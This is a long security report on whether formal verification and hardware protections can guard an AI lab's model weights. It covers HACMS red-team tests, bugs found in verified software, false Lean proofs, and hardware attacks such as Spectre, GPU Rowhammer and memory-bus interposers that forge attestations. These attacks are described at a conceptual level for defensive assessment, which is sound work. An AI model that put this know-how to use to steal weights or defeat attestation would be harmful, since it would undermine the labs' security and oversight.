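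The six-week assessments are much better evidence than the helicopter demonstration, because they let the red team look for attacks that nobody had planned. DARPA says it was so confident that it risked two pilots' lives while the red team tried to hack the helicopter, but Rockwell Collins describes a planned demonstration of two known attacks. Boeing itself staged the camera attack, and the USB device tried only to put the camera away. A safety pilot could override the autonomous system at any time.

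### DEF CON and the ground vehicles

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The quadcopter could not fly, for safety reasons. Attackers could break into the camera software but could not get from there to the controls. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, wrote in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021) that seL4 had beaten them "comprehensively". Neither account gives the number of attackers or the hours they spent, so it is hard to know how much the result adds to the evidence for seL4's security. Someone with a valuable way to break seL4 would also have had little reason to reveal it at a public event.

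HACMS also had a ground team, which worked on a small robot and a heavy military truck. *Starting 2017 off strong*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that then housed the seL4 group, counts four platforms in all. There is less information about attacks on the ground vehicles. Rockwell Collins writes that the red team had full access to the code generator used for both vehicles and had found no security violations in its output, although the red team's final report was still pending.

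That final report, which Cofer and colleagues later quoted, described the HACMS vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack", to a degree rare even among hardened systems in service. It also identified no memory corruption or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed. This is good support for DARPA's claim if "hacked" means escaping from a partition or taking over the vehicle. But the report did not claim resilience against every form of attack, and the assessments concentrated on the parts that the engineers had upgraded.

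DARPA also says it has since applied the HACMS tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it gives no results of attacks on them. During Phase 3, the work on satellites and several other military systems consisted of studies. According to Fisher and colleagues, each study produced a report on which tools might help, and some also included a trial on part of the system.

### Proof or better design?

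The red team never attacked the new design running on an unverified hypervisor, so HACMS can't show how much of the improvement came from proof and how much from redesign.

Redesign clearly accounts for much of the improvement in security. The original quadcopter accepted commands over an unencrypted radio link, and the Little Bird's authentication component was added partly because of the first red-team assessment. Competent engineers could have fixed both problems without a proof assistant. The Phase 1 quadcopter also withstood six weeks of red-team attacks without seL4.

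The red team's first assessment of the Little Bird found one flaw that a proof could easily have missed. The NATO protocol for controlling the helicopter lets any number of ground stations receive its data, so an attacker could use up all the bandwidth by adding stations. Software that followed the protocol perfectly would still have this weakness, because the mistake was in effect in the specification.

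The Phase 2 result depends much more on the kernel, because once attackers have root access to Linux, only the layer underneath can contain them. Rockwell Collins describes how the project team demonstrated this with the quadcopter in April 2017. They first flew it with unverified software that had a flaw, which let the Linux virtual machine reach memory outside its own area. A team playing the attackers got into Linux over Wi-Fi, overwrote the encryption keys and took control of the quadcopter. When they tried the same attack on the secure version, they found only blank memory. They then started a program that copies itself until it overwhelms the machine. This crashed the virtual machine and the camera software, but the operator kept control of the quadcopter and restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds.

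An operator can therefore lose the whole aircraft through a vulnerability in the isolation layer. The demonstration does not show how often unverified hypervisors have such a vulnerability, because the team deliberately flew a version that had one.

seL4's proofs also probably did not cover the Little Bird helicopter. In 2018 Klein, Andronick and colleagues listed the full set of proofs as current only for 32-bit Arm, and listed a proof of functional correctness for Arm's hypervisor mode. The quadcopter's mission computer had an Arm chip and hosted a virtual machine, so it could benefit from the functional correctness proof but not from the security theorems. The Little Bird's mission computer had an Intel Core i7 and used seL4 to host Linux, a combination that the proofs still do not cover.

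DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in their partition is therefore too strong, at least for the helicopter. The kernel did contain them, presumably in part because the Intel version shares much of its design and code with the verified ones. But the evidence for that containment comes from testing, and a lab that ran seL4 on Intel servers would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

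### Six weeks against several years

HACMS made the aircraft far harder to attack. The red team compromised the original Little Bird in less than an hour, but couldn't compromise the rebuilt one in six weeks, or about 240 working hours per person. However, attackers in RAND's OC3 category have several months, and those in OC5 have several years.

A short test provides little evidence about a long campaign, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the red team would need a year on average to find a way in, and is equally likely to find one in any week. The chance that it finds nothing in t weeks is then e^(−t/52). Phases 1 and 2 each included a six-week attack, so the chance of finding nothing in those 12 weeks is e^(−12/52), or about 79%. We should therefore expect the red team to fail even if the system could hold out for only a year on average. Given four years, a team of the same size would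 succeed with a probability of 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%, and a state could use a much larger team.

If the odds of a successful attack were the same every week and both rounds had tested the same software, 12 weeks without success would rule out, at 95% confidence, only systems that attackers would break into in less than about four weeks on average. Both assumptions are simplifications, because the odds surely change from week to week and the two rounds tested different versions of the software.

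A proof can fill this gap because it covers every input. Extra years therefore help an attacker only where the proof does not apply or one of its assumptions is false. Red teams can help find such places, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues value the HACMS attacks partly for uncovering missed assumptions.

The HACMS rules barred the red team from touching the hardware, which protected some of the assumptions a state would be most likely to attack. Rockwell Collins notes that seL4's guarantees on the Little Bird do not cover attacks such as Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, and cold-boot attacks, which recover data from memory after someone cuts the power. A state that wanted an AI model could try both, or bribe someone to install altered equipment. The HACMS results don't show how a verified system would fare against these attacks.

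The final demonstration did include attacks through an insider and a supplier. Fisher and colleagues describe the USB device as the work of a "turncoat maintenance person" and the camera as a part that arrived with malware already on it. Both attacks started in components that the designers already distrusted, and neither altered the kernel, the compiler or the tools that built the software. A lab has many engineers, and one with permission to change those would be a much more dangerous insider.

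### From a helicopter to an AI lab

The HACMS aircraft were also small and unusually stable systems. The Little Bird's original mission software had about 87,000 lines of code, and its flight computer's software had 20,000. The components and the connections between them did not change after take-off. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say their method works best when the architecture alone can enforce the property that matters. They expect diminishing returns if the architecture changes while the system runs, or if security depends on many large trusted components. An AI training cluster has both problems, because it constantly starts new jobs and runs them on large open-source libraries.

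DARPA could give the red team root access to the camera partition because the aircraft could fly without the camera. In an AI data centre, the large unverified software that runs the model must hold the lab's most valuable data, the weights, in memory, so an attacker who takes over that software already has them. Isolation would still help if the attacker could not send the weights anywhere, but the proof would then have to cover what may leave the partition, as with the quadcopter's rule that only box outlines could pass.

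The red team's goal also differed from that of someone stealing weights. The team tried to disrupt or take over the vehicles, so an aircraft passed the test if it completed its flight. A data centre could keep running normally while someone gradually copied out the weights. HACMS did keep encryption keys secret, but those are tiny and only one small component needed them. It is therefore better evidence that verification can protect a key store or gateway than that it can protect the servers that run the model.

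## Why have bugs still been found in verified software?

Researchers have found dozens of bugs in software with machine-checked proofs. Most were in unverified code next to the verified part. Others were in the specification, or in the tools that check proofs and run the finished program. Excluding hardware faults, very few were in code with a complete, checked proof.

### Unverified code around the proof

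CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently mistranslated some valid programs.

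CompCert had six such bugs in its front end, an unverified part that handles the C source. In one case, a program compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert got the answer wrong because it treated the numbers as unsigned, as the copying loop described earlier did. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had correctly assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject oversized numbers.

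Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, which optimises the program, despite about six years of processor time spent testing the compiler. It found bugs in that part of every other compiler it tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

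*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, writing tests, duplicating network packets and interrupting writes to disk. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the operating system.

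Verdi's shim, for example, assumed that one read from the network always returns a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. It also deleted the old snapshot of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between those steps lost the data. The most worrying bug for an AI lab was that Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check user input for them, so a user could hide extra commands inside a permitted one. In a gateway that guards model weights, a flaw like this could let a forbidden request through.

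One crash did occur in code that the tools generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each entry that another server was missing. When that server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, a possibility the proof did not cover.

### A specification that omits the attack

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it performs a handshake, exchanging four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. For more than a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password. Vanhoef found another that lets an attacker read traffic without learning the key.

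When the third message arrives, the device replies with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth does not arrive, the access point sends the third again. An attacker between the device and the access point can force this by blocking the fourth message. The device then installs the same key again, which resets its packet counter.

That reset is serious because the device uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, k, that hides each packet. It combines them with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the counter repeats, two packets p and q get the same stream:

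c = p ⊕ k and d = q ⊕ k, so c ⊕ d = p ⊕ q.

The attacker sees c and d. If they can guess p, perhaps because it is a standard greeting between computers, they can calculate q.

Both earlier theorems still hold, because the key remains secret and the attacker can't impersonate either side during the handshake. But the handshake proof did not model when a device installs the key, and the encryption is safe only if no counter value repeats under the same key. The verification company Galois argues in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the attack did not invalidate the proofs. It blames researchers' habit of summarising such results as "we have proved this protocol secure" for leading readers to expect more than the theorem covers.

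The first fixes were incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, showed that an attacker could still force devices to reinstall the key for group traffic by combining handshake messages with sleep-mode messages. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to reveal the attacks, and used it to argue that the patched protocol is secure. The model had to include the handshakes, sleep mode, encryption and their interactions, as described in a standard of more than 3,000 pages. Formal methods could have found the attack earlier only if someone had thought to model key installation.

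An AI lab could make the same mistake with two separately verified components. One proof might show that the key server gives keys only to approved enclaves, and another that each enclave encrypts correctly. The lab's secrets could still leak if an enclave restarted and reset its encryption counter to zero while using the same key.

A specification can also omit something that the program already does. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug. However, if a programmer relied on the feature, an update could have removed it without any proof failing.

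### Faults in the tools

If the program that searches for IronFleet's proofs crashed, the build tool missed the error message and reported that verification had succeeded. It would then approve any program, even one that claimed "false" was true. The crash was easy to trigger, because IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of the proof-search program and incompatible 32-bit libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the parts of the verification tools that do the reasoning, although they did not concentrate on those parts.

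A different danger arises when a tool translates a program before anyone proves things about it. Hax, from the company Cryspen, translates Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. The theorem is about the F* version, while users run the Rust version. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, wrote five programs to exploit differences between the two. They all compile, pass functional tests and go through Hax without a warning. According to *The Verification Facade*, an article from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, F* then fully verified three of them:

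- A signature program sets a certain bit to 1, and its developer tells F* to assume that the bit is 0. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim about that function.
- A program for arithmetic in post-quantum encryption can produce a number too large for its variable. Hax models Rust's test mode, where the program would stop, but in release mode the number silently wraps around and the result is wrong.
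- An encryption program rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The F* library does not define rotation, so a weaker cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would pass as well.

The other two programs contain loops that F* could prove nothing useful about. F* did not fully verify either program for an unrelated reason, but Symbolic Software notes that projects using Hax usually set F* to accept such modules unchecked.

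Kobeissi built these programs as demonstrations and did not find them in released products. Symbolic Software confirmed that Hax correctly verifies simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps. An honest developer would rarely assume something false about the preceding line of code, but a saboteur inside a lab might, and a colleague who checked only that the proof passed would not notice.

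Bugs can also be in the layers beneath the verified program. In April 2026, a researcher had an AI agent attack lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent ran the library 105 million times on test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

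It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to zero at 2^64, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes for a file with a stated size of 2^64 − 1 bytes. It would then write far more than that. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow. The release notes from Lean (2026) list a fix on 14 April.

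A similar file whose header lists a size of several exabytes could also crash lean-zip, because nobody had verified the code that reads ZIP headers. The theorem about compression and decompression doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to files that the library's own compressor made, and an attacker can send any file.

The most direct threat to a proof is a bug in the program that checks it. In July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the core that examines every step. An independently written checker also accepted the false proof. Brossard used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's creator wrote a fix the day the cause was identified, but warned that AI would keep finding bugs of this kind. The exploit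 works only if malicious code runs while the project is being built, so an honest engineer is unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an attacker could trigger it through a tampered library.

Some false proofs are easier to spot than the July exploit. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, and this proof's list included an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted, whereas the July exploit added no extra axiom.

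### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen also develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with some verified parts, and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a recipient's public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs.

The faults in unverified code had practical effects. One part of libcrux put bytes in the wrong order, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. hpke-rs did not reject certain malicious public keys, so an attacker could force two parties to use predictable session keys. Its 32-bit message counter also went back to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages and then repeated values under the same key, as in the Wi-Fi attack. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then forge messages or read them. Two people chatting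 would hardly ever send that many messages in one session, but a link between servers carrying 100,000 messages a second would reach that number in about 12 hours.

A week after the first reports, in February 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that people still have to test and review everything else, including the compiler and the proof tools. He added that libcrux was a young, pre-release library and had no proof against timing leaks in the compiled program. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had yet found one in the verified code.

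Symbolic Software then looked for bugs in the proof material for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. Its article *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is Cryspen) describes three errors. The simplest is in the specification of decompression, which multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and then drops the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right number for compression, the opposite operation. With d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, when the answer should be 0.

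The encryption specification also left out a conversion, so it added two polynomials written in different forms, like adding metres to feet. One lemma (a smaller theorem used in a larger proof) stated that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit.

In all three cases the Rust code was correct, so the errors did not expose users to attack. But correct code cannot match a wrong specification, so the full proofs should have failed if anyone had run them. According to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them, and no automated build ever switched on the full check. Cryspen's status page still listed the modules as fully verified.

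Bhargavan had written that any change to the code must pass verification again before the developers accept it. Symbolic Software quotes the build settings line by line, and they support its account. The company sells cryptographic audits and was by then in an open quarrel with Cryspen, so its tone deserves some caution, but its evidence is specific enough for others to check.

Kobeissi also examined AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. AWS handled them better because it clearly documented the scope and limits of its proofs and ran them in its automated builds. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston, Breese and colleagues describe the approach for two widely used algorithms. They required proofs about the code AWS deploys, and the proofs had to be fast enough to run automatically whenever that code changed. They also state that the proofs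 cover only selected input lengths and do not address side channels.

### How often the verified parts fail

The bug counts from these investigations are much lower for the verified code than for its surroundings.

| Software | Search | Bugs in unverified code | Bugs in specifications, models, proofs or tools | Bugs in verified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Random programs, six years of processor time | 6 | 2 | 0 |
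| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | Review and testing, over eight months | 11, including the stack crash | 5 | 0 in the protocols |
| lean-zip | 105 million test runs | 1 | 1 | 0 memory errors |
| libcrux, hpke-rs | Code audit | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The libcrux result is weaker evidence than the others because, where nobody ran the full proofs, correct code is the result of careful programming and ordinary testing.

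HACL*, an older relative of Cryspen's library, has a longer record. *Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective by the team behind HACL*, reports about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code, parts of which run in Firefox and the Linux kernel. Bhargavan writes that in nine years of use the developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code and make up little more than 1% of the total.

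People may search less hard for bugs in code they believe is correct. Two of the investigations guarded against this. The researcher who attacked lean-zip first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent would not know the code was verified. Fonseca and colleagues specifically looked for errors in the protocols, which are hard to implement. They found none, whereas one year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users.

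Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified property fails only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or tools that hides it, whereas in unverified code one mistake is enough. This helps a lab that can keep its unverified connecting code small, though a state attacker would look there first and needs only one bug.

### What a buyer can check

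A buyer should get a written list of the verified modules and the property proved for each, because a product name is not precise enough. For instance, the Project Everest team wrote a complete implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They proved the part that encrypts data but never finished the proof for the handshake that sets up the keys. Someone could easily take "verified TLS" to mean that both parts were proved.

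The list should also include what each module requires from its surroundings, such as complete messages, limited input sizes or enough memory. Testers can then concentrate on those requirements. Fonseca and colleagues used this principle to build a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

The buyer should also find out whether the proofs run on every build, and on the version customers receive. The build settings are the best evidence. For one libcrux file, the status page listed a full proof, the file's header listed only a partial check, and the build settings skipped the check by default. Better still, the buyer can rerun the proofs on a clean machine with up-to-date tools and search them for unproved assumptions.

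Another easy test is to break the program deliberately. If an engineer deletes an authorisation check and the proof still passes, either the specification does not require the check or the tools are not working.

Finally, someone other than the specification's author should have reviewed it. For cryptography, reviewers can use specifications that run as programs, as Boston and colleagues did, and try them on known examples. Decompressing a single zero would have exposed the error in libcrux.

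Weight servers and gateways have no published standard with ready-made examples, so security engineers have to list the attacks they fear and find the clause in the specification that rules out each one.

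## Can hardware defeat a proof about software?

Every proof described so far assumes that the hardware works correctly, and the HACMS rules kept the red team away from the machines. Since 2018, researchers have shown many times that attackers can violate the hardware assumption, often without touching the computer. The proofs are still valid, but they apply only to hardware that works as assumed.

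### Leaks from discarded work

When a program reaches a check such as "if the message is at most 64 bytes, copy it", a modern processor often predicts the result and starts executing the instructions that would come next, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving its registers and memory as if those instructions had never run. But any data they loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, stays there.

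That can be enough to leak a secret. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number between 0 and 255, then touch one of 256 places in memory, chosen by that number. If an attacker later times a read from each place, one read will be faster than the rest, which reveals the number. Two attacks published in January 2018 worked roughly like this. Meltdown let a program read the kernel's memory, because the affected processors fetched data before they had finished checking permissions. Spectre manipulated the processor's guesses so that a victim program leaked its own data.

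A correct kernel could still leak this way, because seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing. The developers had no official description of timing to add to their model. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the interface between hardware and software has never covered how fast the hardware works.

seL4's researchers had warned about this in September 2017, in a paper called "Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It". CSIRO's *Crisis*, written after Meltdown and Spectre, repeats the paper's argument that nobody can write an operating system free of timing leaks until manufacturers specify how their processors behave over time. It adds that one variant of Spectre would have failed if Intel's processors had kept separate records of past branches for separate programs. One of the researchers, Qian Ge, was by then changing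 seL4 to close timing leaks between groups of programs.

Similar leaks keep appearing. *SKYFALL*, an attack with a 2026 vulnerability number, exploits a shortcut in the caches of AMD processors. The processor uses a short fingerprint of an address to guess where in the cache the data is, and two different addresses can share a fingerprint. An attacker who controls the host's software can use such a collision to read data from a confidential virtual machine.

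Timing leaks threaten a lab's keys much more than they directly threaten its weights. A leak of 10,000 bits a second would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in less than a thirtieth of a second, but would take about 25 years to reveal a model with a trillion one-byte weights. However, an attacker who also has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

### Memory that changes without a write

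Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write. The data can therefore change even when the kernel refuses every forbidden write, as its integrity theorem guarantees it will.

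Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most labs use as an accelerator. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 and used such errors to damage five image-recognition models. A single flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do so much damage because some of the bits in a stored weight set its exponent. In the 16-bit format the researchers attacked, the exponent has five bits, and the highest adds 16 to it. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, far larger than the numbers around it.

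This is crude sabotage, because a routine test would reveal such a large loss of accuracy. The attacker's program also had to share the GPU with the victim's, and the GPU's error correction had to be off. NVIDIA therefore recommended turning error correction on. The GPU then stores extra bits with each group of 16 bytes. These let it correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips can go unnoticed.

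This defence worked only while flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) found a more intensive access pattern that produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, about 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. If n flips land at random among N groups of bytes, about n²/2N groups will contain two of them. In the memory tested on the most vulnerable GPU, n was about 94,000 and N about 17 million, so the expected number of double flips was roughly 265. *GPUThor* reports 306, and two triple flips. For GPUHammer's eight flips, the same calculation puts the chance of even one double flip at about one in a million.

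With error correction on, GPUThor crashed an A6000 about once an hour. After four days of preparation, it also took full control of the host computer in under two minutes. This takeover is worse for a verified system than a damaged model, because the seL4 proofs assume that devices with direct access to memory behave properly. One version of the attack succeeded even with an IOMMU restricting the GPU's access to memory.

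The largest AI accelerators, which use a different type of memory called HBM, have so far been unaffected by this. Lin and colleagues found no flips in the HBM or the newer GPUs that they tested. That may not last, since the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests that flipped bits in an older generation of HBM. A lab can also watch the GPU's error counters for a sudden rise, although the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

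### A cheap device on the memory bus

Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload even from whoever runs the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel's version, TDX, with NVIDIA's. The system is supposed to protect the model's weights whenever they are in the processor, in GPU memory or on the links between the two.

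In 2025, two research teams demonstrated three attacks that cheaply break this protection, given physical access to the machine. Each team built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM's interposer redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data. It cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap, from the other team, only monitors the memory traffic, but this was enough to extract the key that Intel's older enclave system, SGX, uses for attestation. It cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

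Both attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then extended WireTap to the current DDR5 type, again for under $1,000. Earlier research had estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, though it also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

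The main weakness is that the processor encrypts memory deterministically. With key k, the same message m at the same address a always becomes the same ciphertext:

c = E(k, a, m).

An attacker who sees the same ciphertext c twice knows that the same data has returned, and can gradually build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings without learning the key k. Chuang and colleagues recovered a program's signing key by watching which table entries it looked up while signing a message.

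In this way they took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign false statements for software running outside any enclave, which defeated both SGX and TDX. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. They also presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own and ran the workload with no protection, without breaking the GPU itself.

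This makes stolen attestation keys particularly dangerous for a lab. The attacker doesn't have to reach the lab's servers, because a key from any accepted machine, even one the attacker bought, can sign a convincing attestation. A key server that checks only for a valid Intel signature could then send the weights' decryption key to the attacker's computer.

### What the manufacturers will fix

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity or prevent the replay of old data when the attacker has physical access. Intel kept to that position after the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

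The position is consistent, since both companies design these products for guarded data centres. But customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the data centre's operator. The Blackwell paper lists detection of replayed memory as a protection, and a reader could easily miss that it does not hold against someone with an interposer.

Intel and AMD offer some defenses against physical attacks that they consider out of scope. Newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine, so the deterministic encryption on existing servers cannot be repaired. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a fix needs new hardware.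 Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did vary the encryption with every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a large model.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) adds an attack that drops writes to DDR5 memory. Suppose a verified kernel withdraws a virtual machine's access to some data by changing "allowed" to "denied" in a table. If the interposer drops that write, the processor will later read the old entry, "allowed", which still decrypts correctly. The researchers used dropped writes to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and to forge TDX attestations. The interposer runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install.

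### Attacks that need no screwdriver

A lab may have more to fear from several 2026 software-only attacks on AMD servers than from the physical attacks, which received more attention. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which misdirects memory traffic inside the processor while the machine starts up. It gives a malicious host full access to protected virtual machines, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack with much the same effect, which diverts the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device. As a result, the memory protections are not set up, and the security processor does not detect the failure.

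*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret that one generation of AMD's EPYC processors uses to derive its attestation keys. The secret is in the chip's fuses, so a software update cannot replace it.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer under €50, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer under $1,000, DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation |
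| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer under $1,000, DDR5, control of the kernel | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, AMD SEV-SNP secrecy, checks that rely on NVIDIA attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | Small low-cost interposer, DDR5 | Intel TDX attestation, protected memory on Intel and AMD |
| Fabricked, Mior (2026) | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP memory protection and attestation |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Software access to an EPYC Milan server | The root secret for AMD attestation |

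A remote intruder who has already taken over a hypervisor could use the attacks in the last two rows. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against such an intruder. Verified isolation software could help by preventing the takeover, but it would also need trustworthy start-up code, which the seL4 proofs do not cover.

### Can a kernel control time?

Ge's work on seL4 led to a general defence, which *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) tested on Arm and Intel-type (x86) processors. For each piece of hidden processor state that affects speed, the kernel must either divide it between programs or reset it when the processor switches from one program to another. The kernel divides the large caches and clears the small ones. The time needed to clear a cache can vary, which would also leak information, so the kernel makes every switch take the same time. If a switch could take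 up to W microseconds and this one took x, the kernel waits another W − x.

The method worked except where a processor gave the kernel no way to clear certain hidden state. No software could close the resulting leaks. Sison and his colleagues have therefore proposed a new contract between hardware and software that would require manufacturers to provide the missing controls. Cheshire, an experimental processor based on the open RISC-V design, now provides these controls. One instruction clears all the hidden state in a core and waits for a fixed time.

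seL4 does not yet have a complete proof that it prevents timing leaks on any processor. Sison reported in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that work on seL4's abstract specification was still in progress, with the C code to follow. The first plan would have broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places, so the team changed its approach. The planned proof is for RISC-V, not the chips in most data centres.

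Time protection also makes communication harder. Even if one program may only send data to another through shared memory, information can leak back. When the receiver reads the data, it can push some of the sender's data out of the cache, and the sender can learn something about the receiver from the resulting delay. Copying the data between separate areas prevents this, but added 19% to 34% overhead per page in the team's tests. That is probably acceptable for a gateway, but it would be a heavy burden when moving whole models between machines.

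### Separate machines and verified processors

A simpler defence is to avoid sharing hardware. If a key store has its own computer, no hostile program runs alongside it to time its caches or hammer its memory. This is cheap for a small component and removes many of the leaks that time protection is meant to prevent. It works less well for the machines that run the model, because an intruder who gets into their software can launch the same attacks from inside. GPUThor's attack on the host, for instance, assumed a machine with a single tenant.

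Researchers could also verify the processor. A proof that a chip's design follows its instruction manual would rule out many design errors, but it would not have prevented Spectre, because the manual permits speculation and doesn't specify timing. To rule out Spectre, the specification would have to include something like Sison's contract. Even then, the proof would assume that memory stores bits perfectly, so it would miss Rowhammer, which is an electrical effect. Memory needs its own protection, such as stronger error correction or counters that trigger a refresh of a row's neighbours before they lose too much charge.

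In the near term, a verified processor is most realistic in a key store or a gateway, where a small, slow chip is enough. A lab can't replace its accelerators in the same way, because it depends on their speed and their manufacturers don't publish the full designs.

### Who can reach the motherboard?

Guards and locked racks are still the best defence against interposers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way because someone needs physical access to install the interposer. But KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government could get that access, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

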